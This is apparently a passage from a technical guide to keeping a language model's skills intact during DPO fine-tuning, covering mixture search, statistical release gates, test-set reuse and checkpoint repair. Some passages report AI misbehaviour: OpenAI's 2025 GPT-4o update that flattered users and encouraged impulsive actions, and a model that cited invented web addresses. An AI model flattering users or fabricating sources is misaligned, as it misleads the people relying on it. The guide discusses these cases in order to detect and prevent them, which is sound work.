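
The objective was the geometric mean of the scores *s* on *Q* evaluation tasks:

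$$f = \Big(\prod_{q=1}^{Q} s_q\Big)^{1/Q}$$

A geometric mean gives weak skills more influence than an ordinary average does. Suppose a model is good at law and mathematics but poor at Spanish, and two mixtures would change its scores as follows:

| | Law | Mathematics | Spanish | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Mixture A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
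| Mixture B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Mixture A scores best on the ordinary average, although it halves the Spanish score. Mixture B scores best on the geometric mean, which ranks A below the starting model. A small gain in skill *q* raises the geometric mean in proportion to 1/*s_q*, so at the start a gain in Spanish counts eight times as much as the same gain in law. The developers wanted this extra weight on weak skills because RL can build only on what a model can already do, and a badly neglected skill might never recover.

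The search raised the objective from 0.20 with the hand-made mixture to 0.70. The new mixture also had the highest ordinary average across all the validation tasks, including some that the objective left out. Including those tasks matters because a search that keeps the best of many trials will partly select for luck on the tasks it optimises.

The developers standardised the scores and added a constant to keep them positive, so the increase from 0.20 to 0.70 doesn't mean that accuracy more than tripled. The size of the constant also affects the result. If we add another 0.5 to every score in the table, the geometric mean is 1.00 before training and 1.03 with mixture A, so mixture A now looks like a slight improvement even though it halved the Spanish score. A team using this objective should choose the constant carefully and set a separate minimum for any skill it must keep.

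The small model was useful for exploring mixtures but not for making the final choice, because its best mixture would have done worse than the hand-made one at full size. A team that can search only with a small model should therefore at least compare the best mixture it finds with its existing one on the full-size model. If each trial used as many GPU-hours as the final run, 20 full-size trials would take about 8,000 GPU-hours before evaluation, or 9% of the model's main training.

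### Gains and losses after the first stage

The first stage ran for 382 steps. The developers measured its effects with CapTrack and report these relative changes in score:

| Skill | Change | Dedicated rehearsal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual tasks | +9.08% | Yes |
| Reasoning | +5.09% | Mathematics and science |
| Safety and values | +4.52% | Safety |
| Coding | −2.92% | None |
| Writing | −3.29% | None |

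In the target domain, legal summarisation improved by 5.63% and legal reasoning by 4.71%. Broader measures of ability, default behaviour and correct execution changed by less than 1%.

The three general skills with the largest gains all had related rehearsal prompts, while the two that fell had no dedicated rehearsal prompts. This is consistent with rehearsal protecting mainly the skills it covers, but it is only a correlation, because the mixture contained other data and the instruction-following prompts may have included some writing tasks.

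The smaller changes could also be noise, because the developers saved time by using only 10% to 15% of the examples in each benchmark. The coding test HumanEval has 164 problems, so their version would contain about 16 to 25, and one wrong answer would change its score by at least four points. The overall coding result is steadier because it also draws on three other benchmarks, but the developers report no margin of error. The safety score combines refusals of unsafe requests with harmless mathematics problems and tests of common sense, so a rise of 4.52% does not mean that refusals rose by that much.

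### How Olmo 3 chose its mixture

Ettinger and colleagues used a simpler method to build the SFT mixture for Olmo 3's reasoning models. They started with a base of 100,000 examples and trained a separate model for each category they considered adding, with up to 100,000 extra examples. Each dataset helped on at least one test, so the final mixture included some of each. They also found trade-offs. Adding one set of instruction-following data raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. This method is easy to interpret, but it can miss effects that appear only when several categories are combined.

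The DPO mixture for Olmo 3's Think models had about 65,000 prompts for chat and exact instruction following, 23,000 for coding, 21,000 for science, 19,000 for mathematics, 12,000 for safety and 4,000 for multilingual tasks. Programming scores rose after DPO, unlike Thomson's coding score, but exact instruction following fell, even though about 23,000 prompts targeted it. Including prompts for a skill is therefore not enough to protect it. The pairs must also reward doing it correctly, and Olmo 3's pairs relied on the difference between a strong and a weak model instead of checking whether responses followed each instruction.

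### The second stage

The second stage trained the model to work as a research agent that plans an investigation, searches databases, summarises the documents it finds and writes a report. The developers recorded complete research sessions and picked out the important decisions. Several models continued the session from each of these decisions, so the two responses in a pair had the same history up to that point.

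The developers chose the better response differently for each kind of decision. For planning and searching, they preferred a stronger model's continuation to a weaker one's. For condensing documents and writing reports, a judge scored how well the sources supported each claim, and the developers discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10. Another set of pairs targeted cases where models answered from memory instead of searching. A typical answer of this kind cited seven web addresses that the model had invented. The chosen response in these pairs called a search tool.

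This stage ran for only 67 steps, with sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. To protect what the model had learned in the first stage, the developers used a higher β, a lower learning rate and a single pass through the data. They gave every collection the same modest SFT weight because all the chosen responses were similarly suitable for imitation. The data consisted of research tasks, with no rehearsal pairs. A high β restrains the model only on the pairs in the data, so any protection for other skills had to come mainly from the short run and the low learning rate.

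The developers measured the result with reward@*k*, the average score of the best of *k* attempts. Suppose a model's three attempts at a task score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Its reward@1 is 0.5, its reward@2 is 0.73 and its reward@3 is 0.9. A model that scores 0.6 every time is better on a single attempt, but its reward@3 is still 0.6. For RL, the first model may be the better starting point, because it sometimes produces an excellent answer that training can make more common.

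After DPO, reward@*k* was higher for every *k* tested, on summarisation, expert questions, citation quality and questions about the model's identity. DPO therefore improved typical answers without making the model's best answers rarer. The test prompts were not used in DPO or the mixture search.

This comparison covers both DPO stages together, so it doesn't show what the second one contributed. It also covers only four kinds of task, all of which RL later trained, and none of them shows whether 67 steps of research training weakened the model's coding or its French. The smaller Thomson model skipped the second stage, but it can't serve as a comparison because it started from a different Qwen model.

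### The finished model and the missing comparison

Scores for the original model, Snowdon and the finished Thomson model help to date some of the losses:

| Test area | Original Qwen | Snowdon, before mid-training | Finished Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Multilingual tasks | 77.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
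| Writing | 77.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Resistance to unsafe or misleading prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

The developers report mild forgetting only in coding. Three of the four points lost there were gone before mid-training, so the main DPO stages can't have caused most of the loss, though later stages didn't recover it. The clearest drop was on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, from 54.0 to 47.7 in Snowdon and 48.3 in the finished model. The test has 89 tasks, so the overall drop is about five tasks. The developers plan to use more coding data.

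Multilingual and safety scores fell during value re-alignment and then largely or fully recovered. Rehearsal pairs covered both areas, but so did other parts of the training. The mid-training replay included multilingual text, the weight averaging restored general skills, and RL had its own reward for safe answers. The writing score fell in the first DPO stage but ended above its original level, so final scores don't always show the effect of an individual stage.

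The developers ran all these tests of preserved skills themselves. They kept a separate set of benchmarks for the final evaluation, but several of them, including IFEval and MGSM (a multilingual mathematics test), also appear in the set they monitored during training. An outside firm, Vals AI, tested the model on some legal, tax and finance tasks, but these do not measure forgetting.

*Thomson* doesn't report a run without the rehearsal pairs, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to them. The most useful test would repeat the first DPO stage with the rehearsal pairs replaced by additional legal pairs and everything else unchanged. This would take about 400 GPU-hours, adding less than 0.5% to the compute used to train the model.

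## Setting an evaluation gate

Thomson's developers measured a 2.92% fall in coding after their first DPO stage and continued to the next stage. Whether such a fall should stop a project depends on how much coding ability its users can do without. A team can judge that more honestly before it has a finished model to defend. To set an evaluation gate, the team therefore records the behaviours to keep, a test for each, the loss it will tolerate and the results that would block release, all before training starts.

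### Listing what must be kept

The list should come from what users rely on, because a gate built from whatever benchmarks are at hand will leave gaps. CapTrack's division into ability, default behaviour and execution is a useful starting point. Suppose a team wants to add legal knowledge to a customer-service assistant that works in English and French. Its gate might look like this:

| What to keep | Test | Limit | If the checkpoint misses it |
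|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | Problems with checkable answers | Loss under 2 points on each | Block |
| French | Customer questions in French with known answers | Loss under 2 points | Block |
| Refusing unsafe requests | Unsafe prompts, including past jailbreaks | Loss under 1 point, and at least 98% refused | Block |
| Answering harmless requests that look unsafe | Harmless prompts with alarming words | Loss under 2 points | Block |
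| Keeping a correct answer when the user objects | Factual questions, each followed by an objection | Loss under 2 points | Block |
| Well-formed tool calls | Recorded tasks | At most 5% malformed | Block |
| Length and layout | Ordinary requests | Median length within 20% | A person reviews samples |

Refusals need two tests, one on unsafe prompts and one on harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unsafe ones. They also need a tighter limit on how far the score can fall. If the baseline refuses 99% of unsafe requests, a loss of 2 points triples the number of unsafe answers. On a mathematics test where the baseline scores 80%, the same loss increases the number of errors by only 10%.

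The limit, or margin, should reflect how much harm a loss would do, so the team has to choose it before seeing any results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin calculated from the results shows only which effects the data rule out, not whether the remaining effect is small enough to ignore. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a model compressed to save memory was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

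DPO's reward margins and a model's scores on fixed preference pairs can't replace these tests, because neither shows what the model will write.

### Measuring both checkpoints in the same way

The team should run the baseline checkpoint through the same script as the new one, with the same prompts, decoding settings, answer parser and judge model. A published score can't replace this run, because scores also depend on how they are measured. When Singh changed the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on exactly the same output.

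Decoding settings can determine whether a fine-tuned model appears better or worse than before. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a 14-billion-weight model that appeared to gain 16.7 points on the AIME mathematics test when it always chose the most likely next token. The same checkpoint had become worse in reasoning mode, where it generates lengthy reasoning before answering, so a gate should test the mode that people will use.

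A model can answer the same question differently even when the settings are identical. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 25,000 benchmark questions, always taking the most likely token. When they repeated the run with the same command, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Using a different type of chip or different serving software changed up to 2.8%. These changes come from rounding, because computers get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points, but on one reasoning test it moved by 0.53. Running the baseline twice shows a team how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed.

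Verma attaches a small file to every checkpoint and every reported number so that results can be traced. The file records the exact model version, software versions, random seeds, location of the raw results, and hashes of the prompt template and evaluation script. In one of Verma's projects, a detail as small as calculating a KL divergence with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed a gate's decision.

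The script should also save the result for each item, so the team can follow individual questions as Harmon and colleagues did. In 128 of the 1,707 public comparisons that Singh collected, a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original but got different questions right.

### Testing for a drop or for a tolerated loss

Suppose a team tests both checkpoints on the same 1,000 items. The new model gets 55 items wrong that the baseline had right, and gets 40 right that the baseline had wrong. With *b* for the 55 losses, *c* for the 40 gains and *N* for the number of items, the net change and its standard error are

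$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{N} = -1.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} \approx 0.97 \text{ points}$$

The standard error measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of questions. It is small here because both models answered the same ones. Accuracy was near 80%, so if the team had treated the two runs as unrelated, it would have calculated a standard error of about 1.8 points and missed many real losses.

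One way to judge the result is to test for a drop with McNemar's test, which uses only the 95 items that changed. If training did no net harm, each of these items was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the test compares the 55–40 split with 95 coin tosses. The standard version gives a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version, which is more sensitive because it treats only losses as evidence of harm. It gives a p-value of about 0.08. Both values are above the usual 5% threshold, so the new model passes.

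The other way is to require evidence that the loss is smaller than the tolerated 2 points. The team calculates a one-sided 95% bound on the change:

$$-1.5 - 1.645 \times 0.97 \approx -3.1 \text{ points}$$

The data are compatible with a loss of up to 3.1 points, so the new model fails the second test. Both verdicts are valid because the first test fails a model only on strong evidence of harm, while the second passes it only on strong evidence of safety, and the data provide neither.

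More items can reverse both verdicts. In this table, the shares of losses and gains stay at 5.5% and 4.0%:

| Items | Standard error | p-value for a drop | Test for a drop | 95% bound on the change | Test for a loss under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.95 | 0.44 | Pass | −4.7 | Fail |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.12 | Pass | −3.1 | Fail |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.002 | Fail | −2.3 | Fail |
| 16,000 | 0.24 | Below 0.001 | Fail | −1.9 | Pass |

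With 16,000 items, the team can be sure both that the model is slightly worse and that the loss is within the limit. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports a similar case. For four models, McNemar's test found a difference between the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the tolerated margin of 10. A 10-point margin would be far too generous for most release gates.

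A gate for behaviour that must be kept should use the test for a tolerated loss. With a test for a drop, a careless evaluation makes release easier because it is more likely to miss a real loss. If a model has lost 2 points and about 9.5% of answers change, a one-sided test misses the loss about a third of the time with 1,000 items and about three quarters of the time with 200. With a test for a tolerated loss, the team must collect enough evidence that any loss is within the limit before it can release the model. An undamaged model can still fail this test, and does so about a third of the time with 1,000 items and a limit of 2 points.

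The team can work out in advance how many items it needs. With *d* for the share of items on which the two models differ and *m* for the tolerated loss,

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

The first number limits the risk of accepting a model whose true loss is at the limit to 5%, and the second gives an undamaged model an 80% chance of passing. For *d* = 0.095 and *m* = 0.02, the test needs about 1,470 items. Halving the tolerated loss quadruples that number. A model that has truly lost 1 point is only 1 point from the limit, so giving it the same 80% chance of passing takes about 5,900 items.

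Singh applies this formula to public benchmarks, using the typical rate at which compressed models change their answers. A limit of 2 points requires 2,164 items for MMLU, 1,184 for GSM8K, 800 for IFEval and 749 for GPQA. IFEval has only 541 prompts, too few for this limit. The required number depends on how many answers change, not on how hard the questions are, so GPQA can need the fewest items even though it consists of very hard science questions.

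These figures are a starting point. Fine-tuning may change more answers than compression does, so a team should measure *d* on its own checkpoints. The figures give an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test, which rules out only large losses. That suits a release gate, which has no reason to reject a model for improving. Singh gives the same 80% for a two-sided test, which also rules out large gains, but the chance of passing that test is only about 60%.

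Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, and it got almost half of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused. Trimming is less suitable for a retention gate, because a loss would be most worrying on the questions a model always gets right, and fine-tuning may affect those even if compression doesn't. Trimming also changes how many questions a point represents, since a loss of 20 questions is 2 points on a test of 1,000 but 4 points on a test of 500.

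The gate also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence, as in the 1,000-item example. A sensible rule is to run a reserve set of fixed size once and judge the combined result against a stricter bound. If the team instead keeps adding items until the model passes, the risk is no longer limited to 5%.

### Many tests at once

A gate with 20 tests has 20 chances to go wrong. If each test for a drop has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

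$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The usual correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. But the correction also makes the gate more lenient. With 1,000 items and 9.5% of answers changing, the smallest drop that counts as significant rises from about 1.6 points to 2.7, so a team could hide a real loss by adding more tests.

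Tests for a tolerated loss don't have that weakness. A model has to pass all of them, so if it has lost too much on one skill, its chance of passing is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. But good models rarely pass either. If an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is about 1%. Raising that to 95% would take about 4,700 items per test instead of 1,470.

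Few teams can test on 94,000 items, so most should let only a few tests block release and treat the others as warnings. Combining related items also helps. Ten French tests with 500 questions each could become one blocking test with 5,000, provided the team would treat a loss on any of the ten as equally serious.

Pooling items from different benchmarks can hide a loss that affects only one skill. In a pool of about 25,000 items, a 10-point fall on IFEval's 541 prompts changes the overall score by about 0.2 points. Kübler and colleagues therefore combine a test on all the pooled items, a test on the benchmark with the clearest drop, and a test that merges the p-values from all the benchmarks. For one compressed model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the clearest-drop test gave 0.014. They flag a model if any of the three tests is significant at the 5% level, so the risk of a false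 alarm can be as high as 15%.

### Small losses over several stages

A tolerated loss applies to one comparison. If a model goes through five stages and each is allowed to remove 2% of its score, the total can reach

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or nearly 10%. A model that started at 80 would end at about 72 without ever failing a gate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* attaches a similar warning to its own margins, which apply to a single pass through a process and do not limit what builds up over repeated passes.

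The remedy is to keep one baseline for the whole project and compare every checkpoint with it, so that the 2-point allowance covers all five stages together. The team can still replace the baseline, but it should write down the reason and keep the old scores.

A comparison with the previous checkpoint is still useful. Suppose a model's score rises from 80 to 86 in one stage and falls to 79 in the next. The final score is within 2 points of the original baseline, but the last stage lowered it by 7 points, erasing the earlier gain. Comparing consecutive checkpoints shows which stage to investigate.

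### Reusing the test set

When a checkpoint fails, the team usually changes something and tests again on the same items. After enough attempts, a checkpoint may pass because it happens to suit those items. Keeping the test items out of training doesn't prevent this, since the team still learns about them from the results.

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an automated version of this cycle. A language model analyses the errors of a question-answering system, proposes a change to its prompt or search process, and tests the change. The system's weights stay the same, but the decision whether to adopt a change resembles the one a fine-tuning team faces. The program uses 50 questions to develop changes and holds back another 100. It adopts a change only if it helps on the 50 without reducing accuracy on the 100. In an early run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the working questions but only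 4 on the held-back ones, so the held-back set gave a much more realistic estimate of the improvement.

In five later runs, the final system gained between 5 and 10 points on the held-back questions four times and 1 point once. The 1-point run is the most useful for designing a gate. In that run, the program adopted six changes, five of them to the prompt. Those five changed the score by +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points when they were adopted, but the final system scored 79%, up from 78% at the start. The gate accepted any change that didn't lower the score, although accuracy could vary by 2 to 4 points from one run to the next. A change with no effect would pass such a gate at least half the time.

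According to the paper's abstract, the held-out gate rejected many changes that suited only the working questions. Across the five runs, however, 27 proposals failed on the working questions, and the held-out gate rejected only 2 of the 16 that reached it. Nakajima suggests a stricter threshold, a rule for stopping when gains level off, and a third set of questions for the final result, because the program had used the same 100 questions for every decision.

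Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, worked out how much stricter the threshold has to be. They identify three causes of false promotions: choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and designing later candidates in response to earlier results. Standard corrections handle the first two. The third is harder to correct for because those corrections assume that nobody used the test items to design the candidates.

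Their method, REUSE, limits what the developers learn. After each round they find out only which candidate won promotion, if any, and never see a score. The test items can then influence later candidates only through that list of decisions, and the number of possible lists is finite. The method divides the permitted risk α among all of them. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison may use

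$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways *p* promotions could be distributed among the earlier rounds. With α = 5% and one candidate per round, the allowance is 1.25% in the first round and, after two promotions, about one in a million by the tenth. On a test of 1,000 items where 9.5% of answers differ, the smallest improvement the method can reliably detect grows from about 3.1 points to 5.2, so each decision makes the test set less useful even if nobody trains on it.

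They tested this on a program that built classifiers for forest data, in which a language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. A promotion was false if the new classifier was no better on 50,000 examples that the program never saw. These are the totals for 30 runs with a test set of 2,000:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | Final improvement, points |
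|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Each candidate must pass a 5% test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| The 5% divided equally among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Nearly a fifth of the promotions under the simplest rule were false, yet its final classifiers were as good as those from REUSE. False promotions were harmless on average in this task because the program kept finding real improvements. Dividing the risk equally also prevented false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra correction for adaptive design was necessary. REUSE's clearest advantage over equal division was that it used more of its risk allowance in the early rounds, when large improvements were available. A release gate has less room for error than this program did, because users get the checkpoint that passes, not the average of a long search.

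Sun and colleagues tested for improvements, but the same counting works for a tolerated loss, and it is much simpler if the team learns only whether a checkpoint passed and stops at the first pass. The only possible history before any attempt is then a series of failures, so it is enough to divide the risk by the planned number of attempts. With five attempts, each is allowed a 1% risk, and the example above needs about 2,400 items instead of 1,470.

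If the team also learns which of 20 tests failed, each failed attempt has more than a million possible results, and this simple correction no longer works. But the team needs to know what went wrong to repair the model, so it should keep two sets of items for each behaviour. Developers can study one set as much as they like, while someone else runs the other, sealed set and reports only pass or fail. The team should replace the sealed items when it has used up its planned attempts.

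### Published gates

Verma gives one of the few complete gates in print. It is for models trained with RL on one or a few processors:

| Check | Requirement | If the checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Beats the starting model by more than the usual variation between runs | Don't promote |
| Number of items | At least 500, more for small differences | Test again |
| Starting model | Measured with the same script | Block |
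| Entropy (how varied the model's choices are) | Above a minimum for that kind of model and task | Run further regression tests |
| Variation in reward | The model's attempts still earn different scores | Block |
| KL divergence from the reference | Below a ceiling taken from earlier stable runs | Block if a higher score comes with high drift |
| Format and tool calls | At most about 5% errors | Block |

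Verma sets the thresholds before the run and has a program apply them. The program blocks a checkpoint for low entropy only if the rewards have also stopped varying and the held-out score isn't improving, because low entropy accompanied real progress in some of Verma's runs.

The minimum is 500 items because the ranking changed when Verma extended a 36-item comparison to 500. Five hundred items are enough to detect large differences but not to enforce a 2-point limit. If 9.5% of answers change, a model that scores exactly the same as its baseline has a lower bound of −2.3 points on 500 items, so it would fail.

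This gate is designed mainly to confirm an improvement. It covers earlier skills only through the KL ceiling and the regression tests that low entropy triggers. Verma's own results suggest that internal measurements can miss serious damage. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 23.6 points on AIME in its reasoning mode after RL that updated all its weights, yet a KL measure of its attention patterns was only about twice as high as in a model that had lost nothing. A team adapting the table for DPO should drop the check on reward variation, which applies only to sampled attempts, and add direct tests of each behaviour it wants to keep.

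The large laboratories publish less about their thresholds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check for updates to ChatGPT: automated tests of skills and behaviour, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and trials with a small share of users. At the time, only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, and regression tests against jailbreaks that testers found earlier.

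### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

OpenAI wrote the 2025 account after releasing a model that had passed its checks and withdrawing it within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

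The update used RL rather than DPO, but it was the kind of late adjustment this gate is meant to test. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A gate therefore has to test the combined checkpoint, even if each change has already passed separately.

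The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

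No launch test measured sycophancy, so better statistics would not have helped. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that work part of the launch process. The user trial was also a weak check on sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the new reward used. A model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in it.

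In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the rollback, OpenAI promised more user testing before launch and a wider range of evaluations. According to the longer account, OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

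A written gate can include a similar rule for problems nobody has listed. If an experienced tester reports that a checkpoint seems wrong, the team delays release until someone has turned the concern into a test and run it on both the new checkpoint and the baseline. For sycophancy, the test could be as simple as the one Blank and colleagues used on Olmo 3.

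## Diagnosing and repairing a checkpoint that fails

A checkpoint can fail its gate because training damaged the model, because the model now presents its answers differently, or because the test is wrong. Retraining wastes time if the test is wrong, so the diagnosis should start by checking the test.

### Ruling out a fault in the test

When a result changes unexpectedly, Verma first checks the number of test items, the decoding settings and the code that extracts the answer. The prompt is worth checking too. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) used DPO to train a tool-calling customer-service agent. In the first version, the training prompts lacked the planning instructions that the agent received in use, and the agent's average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Testing a checkpoint with both the training prompt and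 the prompt it receives in use helps to distinguish such a mismatch from a lost skill.

A grading rule that works for one task can also be wrong for another. In Tang's airline and retail tasks, the agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state. Success in the telecom tasks depends on other conditions, and 114 of 170 completed telecom conversations earned full reward although the database did not match the expected state. A gate that applied the database rule to them would have counted all 114 as failures.

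Scoring the same questions in several ways can help distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to follow the answer format. *Thomson* scored some multiple-choice tests by exact match, by the option the model gave the highest probability, and by extracting an answer after the model had reasoned. The probability method was the least noisy, particularly for models that had become worse at following instructions. If a checkpoint fails on exact match but still ranks the correct option first, it has probably kept the knowledge but stopped following the format.

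### Testing whether the skill survives

If the test is sound, the team can try a clearer prompt or add a few solved examples to it. The team should also test the baseline with the same prompt, because examples often help any model. Suppose examples raise the baseline from 80% to 84%. If they raise the failed checkpoint from 60% to 83%, the skill is largely intact and only the model's default behaviour has changed. If they raise it only to 64%, the 20-point gap remains.

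The model may still have the skill even if a gap remains. Zheng and colleagues' model answered old questions wrongly, but brief retraining on half of them also restored its performance on the other half. A team can run the same test on a throwaway copy of the checkpoint. If a few dozen training steps bring the skill back, a short repair will probably be enough.

A team that controls the system prompt can improve it as a temporary fix, as OpenAI did during the sycophancy rollback. This won't help users who write their own system prompts.

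### Reading the DPO logs

DPO software usually logs the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin between them, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. A response's reward is β times the change in its log-probability since the start of the stage. A negative average reward for the chosen responses therefore indicates likelihood displacement, which can occur even when the margin and accuracy are high.

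Tang compared 16 DPO configurations on a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. The 161 preference pairs came from the agent's own conversations. Where one attempt at a task succeeded and another failed, Tang found the point at which they diverged and paired the successful action with the failed one. The configurations varied β from 0.05 to 0.20, the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and the length from 60 to 200 steps, though not in every combination. The test was tau2-bench, a set of 375 customer-service tasks. Tang gives training figures for three configurations:

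| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall reward |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

Choosing by margin or accuracy would have selected the third run, one of the two that failed. Tang found the sign of the chosen reward to be the most useful guide across all 16 configurations. The agent improved when the chosen reward was positive and lost earlier capabilities when it was negative.

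The agent's banking score fell from 0.058 before DPO to 0.01 after it, which is only a drop from about six of the 97 tasks to one. Tang also tested only one model, built the pairs from the same tasks used for testing, and reported no margins of error. If each step used eight pairs, as the settings suggest, the 150-step runs went through the data more than seven times, so overfitting is likely.

Likelihood displacement does most harm in tasks with few correct answers, such as tool use and mathematics. A negative chosen reward is therefore a reason to test those skills early, but it does not automatically justify rejecting the checkpoint.

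The logs are more useful if the team keeps separate ones for held-out pairs and for each collection of rehearsal pairs. If accuracy rises on the training pairs but falls on held-out ones, the model is overfitting. If the logs look normal for every collection but a test still fails, the pairs probably don't cover the behaviour that was damaged. In Tang's telecom tasks, for example, about half of the conversations hit the 50-step limit before the agent took any action. The pairs contained no signal about when to stop gathering information, and the share was still about half after DPO.

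### An earlier checkpoint or gentler settings

The repair that takes the least compute is going back to a checkpoint saved earlier in the same run. Tang's first two configurations differ only in length, and the shorter one scored 0.072 on banking while the longer one scored 0.01. They were separate runs, though, and a checkpoint saved at step 100 of a longer run may differ from the end of a 100-step run, because many schedules lower the learning rate towards the end.

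Capabilities can partly recover in that final phase. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents. The model's instruction following fell at first, then levelled off and recovered slightly as the learning rate declined. The team should therefore test several saved checkpoints instead of assuming that the earliest is the safest, and count each test as an attempt at the gate.

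If no saved checkpoint passes, the next step is to rerun the stage with a lower learning rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on general instructions at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate reduced safety only slightly more than the lower one but badly damaged helpfulness, so a refusal test alone would have missed most of the harm.

Raising β is a less direct remedy, since it limits only how far the training pairs separate. Tang's results don't isolate its effect, because the third configuration also changed the learning rate. If the chosen reward is negative, adding an SFT term or using more distinct pairs addresses the cause more directly.

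### Replay aimed at the loss

When the training data doesn't include the failed skill, the fine-tuning stage needs replay examples that use it, though a small number can be enough. Sabbaghi and colleagues had their safety-trained models answer 5% of the 2,000 prompts from the earlier safety training, or roughly 100, and mixed the answers into fine-tuning on school mathematics. This helped the models keep their safety behaviour.

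The quality of replay data matters as well as its coverage. In trials for *Thomson* on small open models, replacing public replay data with a more carefully curated mixture raised average coding scores by 5.4 points and two reading-comprehension scores by 4.5 and 7.2 points.

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-8B answer general prompts from Tülu 3 before training it on the documents, then used those answers as replay. These answers preserved chat skills better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did. The model kept most of its instruction following when replay made up at least 30% of the training data, but no share preserved all of it. Even training Qwen3-32B only on its own answers lowered its instruction-following score.

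This result is evidence against self-generated replay with the next-token loss, at least at the learning rate used. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so every step moves the model slightly and the errors accumulate. A KL penalty, which Marek and colleagues used in their experiments, is less affected by this noise.

### Merging with the baseline checkpoint

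Merging needs no further training. It averages each weight of the old and new checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$$

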